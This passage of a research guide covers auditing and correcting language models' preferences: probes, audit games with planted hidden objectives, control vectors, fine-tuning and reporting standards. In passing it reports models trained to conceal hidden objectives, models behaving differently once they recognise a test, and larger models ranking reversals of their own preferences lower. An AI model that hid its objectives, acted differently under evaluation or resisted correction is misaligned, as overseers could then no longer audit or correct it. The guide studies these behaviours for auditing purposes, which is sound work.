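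To test whether the model weighs the harms of a miss and a false alarm or follows a fixed threshold, the auditor could tell it that a new treatment has halved the harm of a late diagnosis. If the model weighs the harms, a miss should now be five times as bad as a false alarm instead of ten, and the model should stop flagging patients whose risk is between 9% and 17%. If it follows a fixed threshold, it will keep flagging them. Auditors should write down the prediction before they run the test, because it is easy to explain either result afterwards.

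Betley and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the supposedly random choices between activities. If a model uses its freedom to pick what it likes, reducing that freedom should weaken the correlation between its ratings and its picks. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a tool that reports the time to a fraction of a second, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.53, but the model often waited to see the time before deciding which numbers would stand for which activity. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. Heads normally stands for the first option, so the model has less room to decide after the flip which result stands for which activity.

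An intervention can identify what caused a choice without showing whether a preference or a belief was responsible. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, coding agents had to pick the best of four answers to each question in a file. One model had written all the answers, but random labels attributed them to different models. Claude Code tended to favour answers labelled as an older Claude model's over those labelled as GPT-4o's. When the researchers told it to load only the questions and answers, the bias disappeared, so the labels had caused it. But Claude Code might have favoured the Claude label because it believed that model wrote better answers, so the researchers also asked for ratings of each model's ability. The ratings did not match the pattern of choices.

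In Yamin and colleagues' diagnosis study, the fitted costs passed such a test for new instructions about costs but failed it for corrected probabilities.

### Utilities inside the model

As a language model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, from which it produces its answer. Mazeika and colleagues examined whether these contain the fitted utilities. They took the hidden state h(o) for the description of each outcome o and trained a linear probe, which estimates the outcome's mean utility as a weighted sum of the numbers:

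μ(o) = w · h(o) + c.

The probe also estimates the variance, and the two estimates together predict how often the model will choose one outcome over another. In larger models, the best probe predicted choices almost as accurately as a fit that gave every outcome its own number. The researchers regard this as direct evidence that the models represent utilities.

The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers tested the probes. A large model's hidden state can contain thousands of numbers, and there were only 500 outcomes. With more numbers than outcomes, a weighted sum can usually reproduce any set of utilities exactly, even random ones. To count as evidence, a probe therefore has to predict choices between outcomes it wasn't trained on. Mazeika and colleagues also report the best result from all of a model's layers, which makes the probes look somewhat more accurate than they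 would if the layer had been chosen in advance.

Even a probe that predicts the utilities of new outcomes shows only that the hidden states contain the information needed to compute them. Suppose a hidden state records how many people an outcome would save and how much it would cost. A probe can combine the two into a utility even if the model never does. One way to check is to have the model imitate a miser, fit utilities to the miser's choices, and train a second probe to predict those utilities from the original hidden states. If the second probe works as well as the first, the hidden states contain enough information to compute many different rankings, and the first probe's success doesn't show that the model uses a particular one.

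Altering the hidden state would be more convincing. The auditor could shift it in the direction the probe associates with higher utility and check whether the model chooses that outcome more often, by about as much as the fitted function predicts. The auditor could then check whether the same shift affects the model's recommendations in ordinary work. Without such a test, internal evidence can mislead, as the critic's reward estimates would have in CoinRun.

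### Recovering a known objective

Nobody knows a model's true preferences, so none of these checks compares the inferred function with them. Researchers can get around this by giving a model an objective and testing whether an audit recovers it.

The easiest way to check an inferred utility function is to give the agent a known objective in the prompt and see whether the method recovers it. Abels and colleagues did this with their 23 profiles and compared the inferred weights with the intended ones. The correlation was 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 on the questionnaires. These figures are high partly because many of the profiles were extreme.

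| Intended weight on money | Average estimate from games | Average estimate from questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The games clearly separate a model that should care only about money from one that shouldn't care about it at all. But their average estimates for weights of one third and one half are almost the same. An auditor using this method could report that money matters a great deal to a model, but not that it matters exactly as much as everything else combined. The errors may also come from the models, which had only a verbal description of each profile and may not have followed it perfectly.

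Training an objective into a model gives a more realistic test, since there is no instruction for the auditor to find. Rachum and colleagues describe an auditing game by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which research teams tried to uncover the hidden objective of a model deliberately trained to have one. Bricken and colleagues extended the game to AI agents that investigate on their own. Such games show whether an investigation reaches the right answer, which held-out accuracy cannot establish.

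Two later benchmarks suggest that good tools do not guarantee a better audit. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) found a "tool-to-agent gap", in which tools that do well on their own often fail to help an AI investigator. *Pando* (Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared white-box methods, which use a model's internal workings, with black-box prompting, which uses only its answers. Most white-box methods did no better than prompting on the same budget. This is partly why Rachum and colleagues compare each explanation method with unaided repair. An auditor should likewise ask what an expensive internal tool would reveal that a few more days of careful questioning would not.

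An audit game should also include models without hidden objectives, because an auditor who reports a hidden objective in every model will never miss one. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a hidden objective, and an auditor flags 80% of those but also flags 20% of the rest. The auditor will flag 8 models correctly and 18 wrongly, so fewer than a third of the flagged models will have a hidden objective.

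Methods that succeed in finding planted objectives may not work as well on natural ones. Planted objectives could be easier to find, because the auditors know there is one to find and because training on a single goal may affect behaviour strongly and consistently. A natural preference may be weak, appear only in a few situations, and overlap with others. But researchers can train a model to conceal its planted objective, which could make that objective harder to find than a natural one.

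A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. When Betley and colleagues added a note saying that the giraffe question and others like it were part of an evaluation, the models' bias fell on average. Without the note, Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a possible test in only about 5% of its full reasoning traces, although a model may suspect a test without writing so. The hospital could hide its test cases among ordinary patient records, then repeat some of them with a note saying they are tests. If the model's decisions change, the hospital should fit the utility function only to the cases without the note.

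## Changing a flawed preference and testing again

If an audit finds an unwanted preference, the simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Someone with access to the model's weights can also alter its internal activations as it runs, or retrain it towards a chosen utility function. A more recent proposal is to train models not to contradict themselves. Any of these methods may change the model's answers to the audit's questions, but it is harder to find out whether they changed anything else.

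### Stating the costs in the prompt

Yamin and colleagues gave the four models in their diagnosis study a prompt that listed the loss for a miss, a false alarm and a deferral. They then collected new diagnoses and fitted the losses again. They measured progress on a logarithmic scale, where 0% means that the ratio between two losses didn't move and 100% means that it reached the requested value. For example, if a model treats a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm and the prompt asks for eight times as bad, moving to four times counts as 50%, because it is one of the two doublings needed.

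| Result | Progress | Example (from 2, aiming for 8) | Model most prone to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong way | Below 0% | 1 | DeepSeek R1 |
| Fell short | 0% to 80% | 4 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
| On target | 80% to 120% | 8 | GPT-5, high reasoning |
| Overshot | Above 120% | 16 | Llama 4 Scout |

The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but they moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. The share was highest for DeepSeek. Moves in the wrong direction were more common for the ratio of misses to false alarms, which the hospital cares about most, than for the ratio of deferrals to false alarms.

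On this scale, a miss of the same size counts for more when a model starts near the target. If the target is 8, a model that moves from 7 to 8.5 counts as overshooting, while one that moves from 2 to 6.1 counts as on target. An auditor should therefore report the final ratio as well as the progress.

Instructions about costs can also change a model's beliefs. When the same question about a patient's probability of disease was repeated, the models' answers typically varied by about 0.1. Adding costs to the question shifted the answers by 0.11 to 0.22, depending on the model, with the largest shift in Llama. A model that flags more patients after such an instruction may have adopted the new costs, or it may be assigning the patients a higher probability of disease.

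Conversely, when the researchers supplied the true probabilities, the models acted as if the penalty for deferring had increased. Accounting for this change raised the correlation between predicted and actual improvements from −0.26 to 0.75.

The hospital shouldn't assume that its model will adopt the costs it asks for. Predictions based on the requested costs had a correlation of only 0.56 with the actual improvements, much lower than predictions based on the costs the models adopted. An instruction also works only while it remains in the prompt.

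### Changing the model's activations

A control vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's hidden states as it runs. They often make one by recording the hidden states during two contrasting kinds of answers, such as selfish and generous ones, and taking the average difference.

Cook used games about dividing money to compare control vectors with two changes to the prompt. The models were more averse to inequality than people in similar experiments. Control vectors and reframing the game to hide its social context both shifted the models towards maximising their own payoff. Giving the model a persona was less effective. In a more complex job-search task, attempts to steer the models had less consistent effects.

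Reframing is a fragile correction because if one description of a game removes a preference for equal splits, another may bring it back. A control vector doesn't depend on the wording in the same way, and if it changes the agent's choice, that is some evidence that the altered activations influence the choice. But the vector may represent something that often accompanies selfish answers, such as talk of money, and applying it could have different effects on decisions in a hospital.

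### Fine-tuning towards chosen utilities

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights through further training, so its effects remain when the prompt changes. Mazeika and colleagues used it to move the preferences of Llama 3.1 8B towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly. A real assembly brings together a representative group of people to discuss a contentious issue.

1. They drew profiles from US census data, including each person's age, occupation, income and state, and assigned each profile to the Democrats or Republicans at random.
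2. For each pair of outcomes, Llama 3.3 70B played six of these citizens, who each voted for one outcome.
3. They trained the smaller model to answer "A" or "B" with probabilities equal to the shares of the vote.
4. They also penalised changes to its hidden states on ordinary text, to preserve its general abilities.

After training, the model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6% of the 2,550 test questions, up from 73.2% before, so the number of disagreements fell by about two thirds. Its political preferences also moved visibly away from the cluster that the researchers had described as left-leaning.

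Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the correction generalises to new scenarios, but the test questions may not have been very new. They divided 12,746 questions about 373 outcomes into training and test sets. If the split was random, each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions, and the test mostly paired familiar outcomes in new ways. A model could pass by learning roughly where each outcome ranks. Testing the model on outcomes left out of training entirely would have been harder.

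The researchers also checked whether the model's open-ended answers matched its utilities. The share that named the option with the highest fitted utility fell from 36.6% to 30.0%, and they describe the match as mostly preserved. This doesn't show that the open-ended answers changed along with the utilities. The model already agreed with the assembly on most questions, so its old and new favourites were probably often the same. Testing whether the correction changed the open-ended answers would require looking only at questions where the two favourites differ.

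The target is also open to doubt, because the procedure doesn't include any discussion among the citizens and six votes give only a rough estimate of public opinion. Llama 3.3 70B also simulated the politicians whom the researchers used to measure political bias. If it misrepresents one party's voters and politicians in the same way, the corrected model will look more balanced than it is.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports a more precise correction, in which the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen aversion to risk, β*. For each pair of portfolios, they adjusted the weights to bring the gap between the logits for "A" and "B" closer to

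κ(Δμ − β*ΔR),

where Δμ is the difference in expected return and ΔR is the difference in σ² + μ². They then estimated β from pairs of portfolios that they had not used in training.

| Target β* | Estimated β after training | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (almost indifferent to risk) | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

The study reports that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but based on its standard errors, the targets are about 4 and 3.5 standard errors from the estimates. These misses are too small to matter much in practice. In the earlier choice between portfolios with returns of 8% and 12%, the original model, with a β of about 0.009, should choose the safer one, and both retrained models should choose the riskier one.

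However, all of these questions had the same format. When the researchers presented the portfolios to the original model as a compact table, its estimated β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015. Changing the layout had almost as large an effect as retraining the model to be nearly indifferent to risk. Letting the original model reason before it answered also lowered its β to 0.0050. The study reports these variations only for models without the new training, so it doesn't show whether the installed preferences would persist if the layout changed or the model reasoned first.

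### Training a model to be consistent

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalising a model during training when its answers violate the axioms of rational choice. The idea rests on representation theorems, such as Afriat's theorem about budgets, which establish that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective explains it. If training eliminates the violations, some objective must explain the model's answers, although nobody had to specify it. The penalties also need no human ratings, because a computer can generate the questions and check the answers against one another.

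The simplest of the three penalties Andrews describes is for incoherent probabilities. Suppose a model gives a patient a 60% chance of having an infection and a 50% chance of not having one. A bettor could sell the model a ticket for each possibility, at 60 cents and 50 cents, with the correct ticket paying $1. The bettor would collect $1.10, pay out $1 and make 10 cents whether or not the patient has an infection. The penalty is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of total stakes. The two tickets have a combined stake of $2, so the penalty here is 0.05.

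Another penalty, for choices made under a budget, is 1 minus the critical cost efficiency index. This index can miss a contradiction when the bundle the agent rejected would have cost exactly its budget. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range makes this extremely unlikely, provided the agent spends its whole budget. The questions also have to be difficult enough to produce inconsistent choices. In a 2023 study that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 had an average index above 0.997 when it divided budgets between two goods, so the penalty would have given it almost nothing to learn from.

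The third penalty tests beliefs and preferences together. The model buys assets that pay out in different circumstances, and the test checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function with diminishing returns could explain its purchases. A model can have coherent probabilities and orderly preferences and still fail to combine them.

In a small trial of a similar idea, the risk study's researchers trained some models only on the target preference and others with added penalties, for example for favouring one label or for changing the odds of choosing one portfolio over another when a worse third one appears. The table shows how well the models did on the tests for irrelevant alternatives and preference cycles. The third column converts the effect of the worse portfolio into expected return, as in the earlier comparison of Gemma and Llama.

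| Training | Irrelevant alternatives score | Equivalent change in return | Transitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.920 | 4.1 points | 0.994 |
| Target of 0.0001 only | 0.355 | 2.1 points | 1.000 |
| Target of 0.0001 with penalties | 0.948 | 0.1 points | 1.000 |
| Target of 0.0045 only | 0.587 | 1.3 points | 0.999 |
| Target of 0.0045 with penalties | 0.800 | 0.6 points | 0.958 |

Measured in units of return, training on the target alone made the models less sensitive to the irrelevant portfolio, and the penalties reduced their sensitivity further. Using the scores instead makes it look as if sensitivity rose sharply, because training also raised κ. For the target of 0.0045, however, preference cycles became more common, appearing in 5 of 120 sets of three portfolios. An auditor should therefore repeat every consistency test after training, including those the model passed before.

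### How a correction can fail

Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned the model to write the right letter after a question about which outcome it preferred. A model can meet that objective by learning only how to answer such questions, and it may still recommend, refuse and act as it did before. There is already reason for caution, because some models did not write any better when offered a prize they preferred.

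Greater consistency can also make a bad preference more effective. Suppose the hospital's model treats a false alarm as ten times as bad as a miss, but its choices are so erratic that it still flags 30% of the patients whose risk is 50%. By that weighting, it should flag only patients whose risk is above 91%. If training removes the randomness but not the weighting, the model will stop flagging patients at 50%, and more of them will go untreated. Andrews therefore proposes adding the penalties to other training rather than replacing it. Consistency makes a model easier to predict, and so easier to audit, but the hospital should correct the weighting before or while training for consistency.

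Models may also have preferences about being corrected. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models tended to rank a reversal lower when the original preference was stronger. The researchers don't claim that these models actively resist changes to their values, and the evidence comes from hypothetical questions, as with their other results. Still, it is sensible to run some of the post-correction tests without telling the model their purpose.

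### Testing the corrected model

Repeating the original questions shows only whether the training changed the model's answers to those questions. The auditor also needs to test the model with new question formats, such as free text or a neutral option, and with new tasks in which it has to act. The auditor should run the same new tests on the uncorrected model, because otherwise they can't tell whether the correction worked or the behaviour was already acceptable.

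The most informative cases are those where the old and new utility functions predict different choices. Suppose the hospital's model treated a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm, and the hospital has retrained it to treat a miss as ten times as bad. The old function flags patients whose risk is above 25%, and the new one flags those above 9%. If only a tenth of patients fall between these thresholds, a model whose behaviour hadn't changed would agree with the new function on 90% of patients. The auditor should therefore test many patients whose risk falls between the two thresholds.

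| When the corrected model flags patients with a risk of 9% to 25% | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only when the question resembles the training questions | It learned which answers to give |
| In any kind of question, but not when it works through a list of patients | The new preference affects only its answers to questions |
| In every task, but it now reports higher risks for the same patients | Its beliefs changed, perhaps instead of its costs |
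| In every task, and it also flags patients below 9% | The correction overshot |
| In every task, with the same reported risks and few flags below 9% | Its costs changed as intended |

The auditor should then fit a new utility function and compare it with the old one using rankings or ratios, such as the number of false alarms that the model treats as equal to one miss. The comparison should also cover preferences that nobody meant to change. For example, a model that has learned to give more weight to missed diseases might also order more scans.

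Once developers have trained a model on a set of questions, or used its score on them to choose between versions, good results on those questions are weaker evidence that the correction worked. An auditor who expects several rounds of correction should reserve a fresh set of outcomes and tasks for each one.

### What an audit report should state

Another auditor should be able to repeat the work from the report alone. It should include:

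- **The exact model.** Give the dated version, the test dates, the system prompt and any tools. The risk study identifies one of its models as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", which is specific, and another as "gemini-flash-lite-latest", a name that may refer to a different model later.
- **The intended preferences.** State who chose them and when. If they changed after the first results came in, explain why.
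- **The questions and tasks.** Include the full wording, every outcome, the permitted answers, the order of the options and any role the model had to play.
- **The sampling.** Give the temperature, the random seeds, the number of answers per question and the treatment of refusals. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's fitted utilities were more sensitive to the number of answers than to the temperature.
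- **The fitting method.** Name the random utility model and anything the auditor fixed in advance, such as the precision or a penalty on large utilities. If the method uses the agent's beliefs, explain how the auditor measured them.
- **The results, with their uncertainty.** Set each score beside what a random agent, or one that always takes the most common action, would achieve. Report failed tests as well as successful ones.
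- **The other explanations.** List the bugs the auditor looked for, the test for each and any that remain possible.
- **The correction.** Describe the instruction, control vector or training data, and identify the questions held back from training. Give the results before and after on the same tests, including any that got worse.
- **The raw answers and the code.** With these, a reader who disagrees with the fitting method can try another without paying to question the model again.
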